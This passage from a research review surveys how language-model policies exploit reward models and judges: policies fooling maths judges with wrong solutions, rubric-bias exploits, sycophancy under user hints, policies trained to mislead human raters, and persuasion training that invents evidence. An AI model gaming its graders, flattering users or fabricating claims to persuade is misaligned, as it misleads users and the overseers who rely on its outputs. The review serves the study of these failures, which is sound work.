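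The gold judge may have failed partly because the training judges had learned to copy it. When the researchers trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning only, without showing them the gold judge's reasoning, policies trained against them earned high proxy reward and low gold reward, as they had with non-reasoning judges. The researchers conclude that a judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. But a judge that copies another's reasoning probably copies some of its mistakes too. A policy that exploits those mistakes gets high scores from both judges, so reasoning judges may appear better partly because their errors are harder to see in this kind of experiment.

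### How much the judge thinks

The researchers also varied how long the judge reasoned. They ran the gold judge at low, medium and high effort and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate the reasoning from each setting. They measured agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge's effort | Average length of reasoning, in tokens | Agreement with the gold judge |
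|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained against the low-effort judge reached a high proxy reward fastest and showed the worst overoptimization. Policies trained against the medium-effort judge earned more gold reward, especially those that started from Qwen2.5, but on average still less than policies trained against the high-effort judge. At face value, a judge that reasons more is harder to exploit.

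However, the low-effort judge also had fewer training examples than the others, about 125,000 compared with about 165,000. In addition, the gold judge produced the final scores at high effort, so the high-effort judge was its closest copy. Longer reasoning may have helped the high-effort judge catch more bad answers, or just reproduce more of the gold judge's habits.

The judge's size matters as well as its reasoning effort. When a reasoning judge had only 1.7 billion parameters, gold reward still fell late in training, but it peaked higher and fell less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

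### A test score that doesn't predict robustness

Developers usually choose a judge by how well it agrees with trusted labels on a fixed set of answers. In these experiments, that agreement was a poor predictor of what happened in training.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold reward by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given evaluation criteria | 89.7 | Low |
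| 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasons, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasons, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |

The non-reasoning 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the reasoning 4-billion-parameter judge did, but policies trained against the larger judge ended with much lower gold reward. The 4-billion-parameter judge trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and the 8-billion-parameter judge not trained on that reasoning agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but training policies against them produced opposite results.

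A fixed test set contains the kinds of answers that existed when it was assembled. Training moves the policy away from those answers, so the judge's agreement with the test set's labels becomes a weaker measure of its reliability. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), likewise concludes that a reward model's accuracy on fixed comparisons may not match its performance in selecting answers or in training.

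### A study with the opposite result

Raychev and colleagues trained policies to write short stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, the reasoning judge matched the gold labels on a fixed test more often than the judge that answered immediately, but training against the latter produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average difference in peak gold rating was 126 Elo points, enough for the better policy to win about two comparisons in three. Policies trained against reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average compared with 60.

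Training a reasoning judge for longer could make it less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved several versions of one judge during its training. The version that matched 79.2% of the gold labels produced a better policy than a later version that matched 82.3%.

The gold judges may explain why the two studies disagree. In both, policies got the most gold reward when the training judge worked in the same way as the gold judge. The Meta and Yale team used a gold judge that reasons, while Raychev and colleagues used one that answers immediately. Raychev and colleagues suggest that preferences shared by the training and gold judges could account for part of their result, though they haven't tested this.

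Reasoning judges trained only with rewards for the right verdict did badly in both the story-writing study and the Meta and Yale study. The story-writing judges learned this way because their gold judge produced no reasoning to imitate. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't seem to protect a judge from exploitation.

Neither gold judge is a reliable measure of quality. When Raychev and colleagues had a larger model compare the best policies from each kind of judge, the policies trained against non-reasoning judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, about half. In one pair of runs, 94% of the stories from the non-reasoning judge's best policy opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect this repetition across hundreds of stories.

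Both studies kept the policy's thinking off. Nobody has yet compared all four combinations of thinking and non-thinking policies and judges, which would show whether a reasoning judge still helps when the policy can reason about the judge.

### Gold scores that can't be fooled

Mathematics problems avoid the trouble with gold judges because the researcher knows the right answer. The judge isn't given that answer, so it has to decide from the solution alone. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used this set-up to train two small policies, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The judge read the policy's worked solution and said whether the final answer was correct. The results below are for the smaller policy after 150 training steps, tested on problems it had not trained on.

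| Judge (Qwen2.5) | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The weakest judge ended up accepting every answer while the policy got worse at mathematics. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted more answers without any gain in accuracy. One wrong solution it accepted came from the larger policy. The solution was fluent and correct at every step except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

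Wang's results give little support to the theory that a judge becomes exploitable when the policy matches it in ability. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger lead in ability over the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. Yet its rejection rate for wrong answers halved after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the stronger judge. Policy size had no consistent effect. The larger policy took longer than the smaller one to fool the 3-billion-parameter judge but less time to fool the 7-billion-parameter one. If thinking mainly makes a policy more capable, these results are mild evidence that thinking wouldn't by itself speed up exploitation.

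The judge's initial ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones better predicted how thoroughly policies eventually fooled it, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings. Accuracy on a fixed test is therefore informative but not sufficient. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge and an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge started with nearly the same accuracy, but by the end the OLMo judge had lost 85% of its ability to reject wrong answers and the Llama judge had lost 67%.

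In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) suppressed the policies' reasoning and trained them against their own judgements of school mathematics answers. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct, measured against known answers, stayed at 20%. The errors also fooled judges from other model families. Even when Zhou required judges from three families to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers. This supports the earlier result that a policy can find widely effective exploits without reasoning.

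Zhou also points out that the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. A policy that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80 points, and this one reached 74. If thinking raised its accuracy to 90%, the gap could be no more than 10 points, even if the judge accepted every answer. Thinking therefore limits exploitation on problems it helps to solve. This limit doesn't apply to requests for advice or an essay, which have no clear line between right and wrong answers.

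### Rubrics as a partial defence

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to a prompt, such as "mentions when to see a doctor". Rubrics should make a judge less likely to reward general polish. The Meta and Yale team had the gold judge write criteria for every prompt and gave them to the non-reasoning 14-billion-parameter judge. That judge's agreement with the gold judge rose by about two points, but the policies still overoptimized.

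That judge used the criteria only as guidance for a single overall score. Marking each criterion separately, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for medical answers, may work better. Exploitation stayed low against their strong grader, gpt-oss-120b, which was also the Meta and Yale team's gold judge. An unwarranted refusal would earn little on a criterion that requires a specific fact, even if the refusal came with a persuasive justification. But the medical policy was different, and it might have found another exploit in a longer run.

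A strong grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Even after training with the strong grader, judges who assessed the medical answers without the rubrics preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. This may explain why the trained policy's answers became more complete but less accurate.

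*Rubric Dropout* changes the rubric during training by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same subset for every answer to a given prompt. A habit that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing on the steps where that criterion is missing. The paper tests this by training an 8-billion-parameter policy on science questions, with a stronger judge providing the gold score. With the full rubric, the gold score fell from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it fell from 69.8% to about 53%. The decline is smaller but still large, probably because each criterion still pushes the policy in the same direction on average. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes a complementary approach, repairing faults in the rubrics before training.

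Rubrics also leave the grader's own biases in place. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one bias at a time in a rubric-based judge and trained Qwen3-4B against it. The policy learned to exploit a bonus for certain words or for a blessing in the answer after 68 to 116 steps. It took 460 steps to exploit a bonus for self-praise on medical questions and 478 on a set of instruction-following tasks. In two other runs, it never learned to exploit the planted bias.

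Qwen3-4B could easily write self-praise, producing it 95% of the time when asked directly. But early in training, the odds that an answer contained self-praise were only about half as high for good answers as for poor ones, so rewarding good answers tended to suppress it. Biases that were more common in good answers took hold sooner. This pattern comes from six runs, but it suggests that thinking could matter most if it leads a policy to praise itself in answers that are otherwise good, which would remove the obstacle that delayed this exploit. In the paired runs by Bhaskar and colleagues, self-praise grew almost twice as much in the thinking policy. Wang and colleagues didn't compare Qwen3-4B's thinking and non-thinking modes, but doing so in their set-up would test this directly.

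## Sycophancy tests with reasoning switched on and off

Researchers can study how reasoning affects sycophancy without training a model. They add a user's wrong opinion to a question and compare how often an existing model adopts that opinion when it answers directly and when it reasons first. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, did this with six models. Reasoning made five of them less likely to give up a correct answer for a user's wrong one, and made the sixth about twice as likely to do so.

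### How far reward models favor agreement

Sycophancy tests are relevant because a reward model can teach a policy to agree with users. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy in human preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

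The researchers then used the reward model from the training of Claude 2, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, to pick the best of up to 32 answers. As the number of answers grew, the chosen ones became less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But feedback on a user's arguments became more biased towards what the user wanted to hear, according to a forum summary of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When the researchers put a request for truthfulness at the start of each conversation, the same reward model chose less sycophantic answers, some of which it had evidently rejected without the request.

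In another test, the reward model scored answers to users who had each stated one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts, so typical agreeing answers would probably be preferred less often.

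These figures suggest that what a policy learns depends on how well it corrects people. Suppose a policy agrees with a false claim in half its answers, and the reward model picks between two of them. Half the time, one answer agrees and the other corrects. If the corrections are curt and the agreeing answer wins 95% of these contests, about 73% of the selected answers are sycophantic. If the corrections are well explained and the agreeing answer wins 45%, the share is about 48%. The same reward model would make the first policy more sycophantic and the second slightly less so.

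*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting policy's high-reward answers. Extended reasoning could weaken this effect by helping the policy explain a correction, or strengthen it by helping the policy agree more convincingly.

Newer evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weak and depends on the dataset. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human judgements, including HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used. They separated claims that deserve agreement from claims that don't. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

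| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, people favored agreement more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The reverse was true in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote on answers to their own questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when people favor agreement for good reasons, a reward model trained on their choices may learn that agreement in general is good. This would be a case of causal Goodhart.

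They also trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps against judges whose instructions emphasized or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasizing these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, whereas randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it. A policy can therefore exploit some reward models and judges by agreeing, but how much this helps the policy varies a great deal.

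### The same question, with and without a hint

Feng and colleagues used about 3,100 objective questions, on subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and about 3,100 subjective ones, such as moral dilemmas. They first asked each question neutrally, then added a hint in favor of an option that was neither correct nor the model's original choice. In one version, the user said, "I think the answer is (B), but I'm curious what you think." In another, they presented the option as a Stanford professor's suggestion. They told the model either to give only its answer or to think step by step first.

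The table shows how often each model switched to the hinted answer on objective questions that it had originally answered correctly.

| Model | User's hint, direct | User's hint, reasoning | Professor's hint, direct | Professor's hint, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
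| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning seems to help mainly because the model works out the problem. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning in cases where an open model followed the hint when answering directly but not after reasoning. Most often, the model ignored the hint in its reasoning. Explicit disagreement was less common, though models disagreed with the professor more often than with the user.

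Some of the benefit may come from the instruction to think step by step rather than from the reasoning. Feng and colleagues used a tool that estimates, from a model's internal state, which answer the model favours. In the three open models, the instruction shifted this estimate away from the hinted answer before the model had written anything.

The rates also make some models look more committed to their original answers than they were. When the user hinted at an answer, Llama switched to an option other than the hinted one in 4% of cases when it answered directly and 31% when it reasoned. Feng and colleagues see this as independent thinking, but it could also mean that Llama's reasoning is unstable. A smaller test suggests that reasoning gives at least some protection against sycophancy. On 100 objective questions, when a user said they liked a wrong option, Llama's accuracy fell from 49%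 to 20% without reasoning and from 54% to 47.5% with it.

o3-mini always reasons in hidden text before it replies, so the instruction to answer directly removed only the visible explanation, and its figures don't compare thinking with no thinking. The other five are chat models whose step-by-step reasoning is part of the reply. If their developers trained such replies against a reward model, it could have scored the reasoning too, whereas a reward model normally doesn't score a thinking policy's thoughts.

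Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results depended on the kind of pressure. When the user expressed a liking for a wrong option, Claude adopted it on 5 of 100 objective questions with reasoning and 9 without, a difference that could be chance. When the user replied to Claude's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", its accuracy fell from 88% to 60% with reasoning, but only from 81% to 75% without. Reasoning seems to have made Claude more willing to reconsider, which is useful when a user has a good objection but harmful otherwise.

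### Questions without a right answer

All six models followed hints more often on subjective questions than on objective ones. When told to answer directly, o3-mini followed the user's hint on about 3% of objective questions and 27% of subjective ones, counting only the questions for which Feng and colleagues could classify its behavior. With visible reasoning, the figures were about 1% and 13%.

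Reasoning also protected less reliably against sycophancy on these questions. The next table shows the number of questions where reasoning removed sycophancy (the model followed the user's hint only when answering directly) and the number where it added sycophancy (the model followed the hint only after reasoning).

| Model | Objective, removed | Objective, added | Subjective, removed | Subjective, added |
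|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 332 | 26 | 624 | 86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 165 | 69 | 315 | 278 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 147 | 89 | 71 | 194 |
| GPT-3.5 | 170 | 88 | 225 | 598 |
| o3-mini | 60 | 13 | 463 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 | 159 | 7 | 615 |

On subjective questions, reasoning increased sycophancy on net in three of the six models. The increase was largest in Claude, which followed the user's hint on about 1% of these questions when answering directly and 22% after reasoning. Feng and colleagues' general conclusion that reasoning reduces sycophancy therefore holds better for factual questions than for subjective ones.

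With the professor's hint, by contrast, reasoning removed far more sycophancy than it added in every model except Claude, where the two roughly balanced. Reasoning had more sycophancy to remove because direct answers followed the professor more often than the user. GPT-3.5, for instance, directly answered in line with the professor on 89% of the classified subjective questions and with the user on 32%.

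Two features of the test make the subjective results hard to interpret. First, most of these questions offer only two options, so a model that changes its answer for any reason can only switch to the hinted option, and the test counts every such change as sycophancy. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint would show how often the answer changes anyway. Second, an opinion can be a legitimate reason to reconsider a moral dilemma. Bhattacharjee and colleagues first classify whether the user's claim deserves agreement, to avoid treating all agreement as a fault. Feng and colleagues' subjective test has no such step.

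### When the reasoning defends the hint

Three doctoral students read 200 cases in which a model followed a hint after reasoning, and described what went wrong. GPT-4o then used the resulting categories to classify the rest. On objective questions, the reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and the model suddenly switched to the hinted answer in its conclusion. Less often, the model made a mathematical error or invented a fact. On subjective questions, it typically gave only the arguments for the user's side.

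In one example, Qwen was asked to find a sum of squares, and the user suggested 12.5. Qwen made several algebraic mistakes, arrived at 2, and then chose 12.5 without explaining the difference. In another, a user suggested that astronomers first measured Pluto's diameter accurately from Hubble images. Qwen dismissed the correct method, which used eclipses of Pluto and its moon, and praised the Hubble images as a breakthrough.

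The second kind of error matters more for reward models, because a reader who doesn't know the subject could find the explanation convincing. A reward model may score a wrong answer with such an explanation higher than the same answer alone. Reasoning hidden from the reward model can't raise the score directly, but it can supply arguments for the final answer.

A hint can make a wrong line of reasoning more likely, just as a misleading example can, so these examples don't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone. In the open models, the estimated leaning towards the hinted answer often grew during the reasoning, so the models had not always settled on that answer from the start.

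### Reasoning length in newer models

The models in that study are old by late-2026 standards. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, all of which reason before answering. They asked 462 questions about images, including clock faces, pathology slides and mathematical diagrams. For each question a model answered correctly, they applied five kinds of pressure, from stating a wrong answer to claiming that most people believed it. They applied the pressure both in the original question and in a follow-up message.

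| Model | Adopts wrong answer, pressure in the question | Adopts wrong answer, pressure in a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |

The ability to reason at length didn't eliminate sycophancy. The length of a model's reasoning also didn't reliably predict whether it would give in, since the correlation was weak and its sign varied between models and kinds of pressure. Mistral and Grok both ran at a high reasoning setting, yet Mistral had the highest rate in both columns and Grok the lowest in the second.

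More reasoning could still affect sycophancy even though the correlation is weak. Hard questions probably lead to longer reasoning and also leave a model less sure of its answer, which could hide a benefit of reasoning. A model that accepts the user's answer might also stop reasoning early, which could hide a harm. Islam and colleagues ran each model at a single reasoning setting, so their data can't separate these effects. Running one current model at several settings on the same questions would separate them.

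They did test whether the content of the reasoning affects the answer. They took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and had it answer again with the user's claim still in place. This corrected 79% of the sycophantic answers on mathematical questions but only 31% on pathology images. Correct reasoning therefore protects a model much better when the answer follows from a series of steps than when it depends on judging a picture. Most requests to a chat assistant for advice or feedback are probably closer to the second case.

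### The claim that stronger models rationalize more

*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) argues that more capable models are better at inventing reasons for a wrong hint on hard problems, in which case longer reasoning might make sycophancy worse as models improve. The test used the 100 school mathematics problems with the longest solutions, and in each the user claimed to have calculated an answer that was wrong. GPT-5.1 adopted the user's answer on 8 problems and GPT-3.5 on none. Chang attributes this to GPT-3.5 being unable to connect its own work to the user's number. In one example, GPT-5.1 correctly calculated 360 stories, then invented a 10% bonus to reach the user's answer of 396.

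If both models were equally sycophantic, a split of 8 to 0 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the split comes from only eight answers, and the two models differ in far more than their ability to reason. The pattern also reversed on 500 easier problems. Even when a second model checked each answer, GPT-3.5 adopted the user's number 24% to 32% of the time, while GPT-5.1 did so less than 1% of the time.

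The explanation is also weak because a model can copy a hint without rationalizing it. When GPT-3.5 had to answer the easier problems immediately, it repeated the user's number 68% of the time. GPT-5.1's invented bonus shows that a capable model can rationalize a hint, but not that this ability caused it to follow the hint.

Chang compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning and found the opposite of Feng and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5. On the 500 easier problems, the sycophancy rate rose with reasoning from 68% to 87% for GPT-3.5 and from 44% to 54.5% for GPT-4o. However, when asking for reasoning, Chang also told the models to be rigorous and to verify all premises before concluding. The user in this test was also surer of the answer, and the models had to produce a number instead of choosing from a list. Any of these differences could have affected the rates, so a result from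 one prompt is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning in general.

### From a finished model to a training run

An on-and-off test can help someone decide whether to turn on reasoning for a particular task, but it measures only habits a model already has, not how quickly a reward model would instill them. Suppose a policy trains without thinking against a reward model that slightly favors agreement, and goes from following 10% of wrong hints to following 40%. Turning on thinking afterward might lower the rate to 15%, because the policy would check the facts and training had never rewarded its thoughts for ending in agreement. If the policy had been thinking all along, training would have reinforced any thought that led to a pleasing answer, and the policy might have reached 40% in half the time. The test on the finished policy would show the same drop whether or not thinking during training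 would have made it learn the habit faster.

The theory of exploitation depends on how common a habit is before further training, which this test measures. On questions it had first answered correctly, Qwen-2.5-7B followed the user's wrong hint 38.3% of the time when answering directly and 8.2% when reasoning. Under the simple take-off formula, the push towards a habit is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the habit's frequency. If agreement earned the same bonus in both modes, the initial push would be only about a third as strong with reasoning, so reasoning should delay the exploit.

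But the calculation leaves out other effects of thinking on learning, which can outweigh a lower starting rate. Before training, Bhaskar and colleagues' thinking policy would have looked less prone to the "absolutely" exploit than their non-thinking policy, yet it learned the exploit about 30 steps sooner.

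## How persuasive wording and length sway human and model judges

Reward models learn many of their mistakes from the people whose judgements they are trained to predict. People often accept a wrong answer that comes with a persuasive argument, and they tend to prefer the longer of two answers. Policies that don't think before answering already exploit both weaknesses. If thinking makes exploitation worse, the effect should be largest for persuasion, because a policy could use its thinking to work out what will convince a reader.

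### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check a policy's answers from before and after its training. In one task, the policy received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters saw the passage and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the policy wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it.

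For the reading task, the researchers trained policies against two reward models, a specialized one based on careful judgements of such arguments and a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which is roughly what raters check. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

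| Task and reward | Raters' approval | Raters' errors | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' actual accuracy barely changed. After the policies were trained with the specialized reward model, raters judged their answers less accurately than chance. Policies trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled raters far less often, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the raters' mistakes.

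Before training, the reading policy often supported its wrong answers with irrelevant evidence or contradicted itself. After training, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The programming policy wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, but its faulty programs passed the three to five tests that raters typically wrote.

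Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so the raters had to rely heavily on the argument. With more time they would probably have caught more errors, but Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback developers use comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each judgement.

The reading policy gave its answer first and then argued for it, with no chain of thought in which to plan a deception. Training reinforced the arguments that scored well.

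### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured persuasion directly by having nearly 77,000 British adults rate their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale. Participants either talked with a language model between ratings or were in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This best-of-n selection is mild optimization, with about 1.6 nats of divergence per reply.

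This selection made two open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive but reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The smaller Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average, possibly because their replies varied less. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,000 persuasive conversations made their claims more accurate but did not significantly increase persuasion.

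The loss of accuracy looks like a side effect of favoring replies with more checkable claims. The selection added about one such claim per conversation, and the number of claims was the best predictor of persuasion across the experiments. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell further but it became no more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the role of quantity by comparing newer models with elite competitive debaters. The models normally replied at once, with almost 300 words, and were 4.1 points more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' usual message length and writing speed, the advantage disappeared, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation.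 The limit changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But across conversations, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words was.

Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If preference annotators react similarly, a reward model trained on their choices will favor answers with many claims and barely penalize false ones.

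### Training a policy to persuade

The persuasion reward model only selected replies, so the persuading model never learned from its scores. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to persuade. The models played the prosecutor in historical London trials, using a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported its probability of conviction after each of three messages. The reward was the increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct format.

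Against a juror that started at 10%, the smaller policy's average gain rose from 49 to 86 percentage points in 100 training steps, close to the maximum of 90. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. The policies also invented more evidence when tested on tasks they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Honest methods such as logical argument also worked, but the reward did not depend on whether a method was honest.

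These policies reasoned before each message, but they don't seem to have planned all of their invented claims. When Wei and colleagues asked them whether such claims were true, policies from later in training were worse at spotting the false ones. After extra training, the policies were almost perfect at this test but used about as many manipulative tactics as before. In another run, the policy's reasoning showed that it knew the list of forbidden tactics in its instructions, but its messages still used them. The main comparisons include no policy trained without reasoning, so they can't show whether reasoning sped up any of this.

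Persuasion learned against one model can also work on others. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter policy trained to persuade one Llama model also became better at persuading a Mistral and a Qwen model, so it had evidently learned more than the Llama model's quirks.

### The same persuader with thinking on and off

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested how persuasive the same models were with and without thinking, using only other language models as readers. The persuader argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that the reader had answered correctly. When the reader couldn't see the persuader's thoughts, turning on thinking changed the persuasion rate by −8.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. They suggest that thinking led persuaders to include conflicting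 points in their arguments.

Showing the reader a model's thoughts raised persuasion by 21 points on average, but most of the increase did not come from their content. The researchers replaced Hunyuan's thoughts with other text and measured how often a small Qwen model changed its answer.

| Text added to the argument | Reader persuaded |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's thoughts | 65.8% |
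| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thoughts on the question | 32.4% |

A judge that shares the Qwen model's weakness would reward long thoughts even if they were nonsense, which is a good reason to remove thoughts before scoring an answer. Readers that thought before answering were harder to persuade, by about 3 points when the persuader's thoughts were hidden and 10 when they were visible.

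The test is limited as evidence about planning. The persuaders had no training in persuasion and knew nothing about the reader, so they had little to plan around. Their arguments were also a form of written reasoning, even with thinking off. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 open models still answered at length a third of the time when told to show no working. The paper also notes that users can no longer switch off reasoning in flagship models, so an experiment on those would have to compare different amounts of thinking.

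No one seems to have published a comparison of this kind with human readers. Comparing a reasoning model with a different chat model would be a poor substitute, because developers' other training choices have large effects. In the 2025 experiments, two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasion and 12.5 points in the share of accurate claims. Neither is a reasoning model, so reasoning can't explain these differences.

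### Why reward models favor long answers

Length is a much simpler exploit than persuasion. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of early preference training came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against reward models for three datasets: researched answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). They grouped answers of similar length and checked how much the reward rose within each group. Any remaining gain came from a shift to longer answers.

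| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

In the WebGPT dataset, annotators preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores depended heavily on length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the few comparisons that reward models learned to predict confidently. In most of these, annotators had preferred the longer answer. Length is easy to detect, so it can dominate the score when the real reasons for a preference are hard to learn.

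One experiment replaced the learned reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting policies to the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets. The figures for policies trained with the learned reward models were 58%, 58% and 63%. A reward based only on length therefore reproduced almost all of the measured improvement.

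Some of that improvement may have been real. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model worked much less well on WebGPT and RLCD, with win rates of 48% and 52%, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policies' answers. The researchers suspect that training for length under a KL penalty led policies to write more descriptively instead of repeating themselves. But the simulated annotators were language models and may have favored length themselves.

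Balancing the preference data by length helped only sometimes. On Stack, it removed the correlation with length, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers that won 57% of comparisons with those of the standard policy. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, which suggests it had learned little except length. On RLCD, most of the correlation remained.

### Scoring that corrects for length

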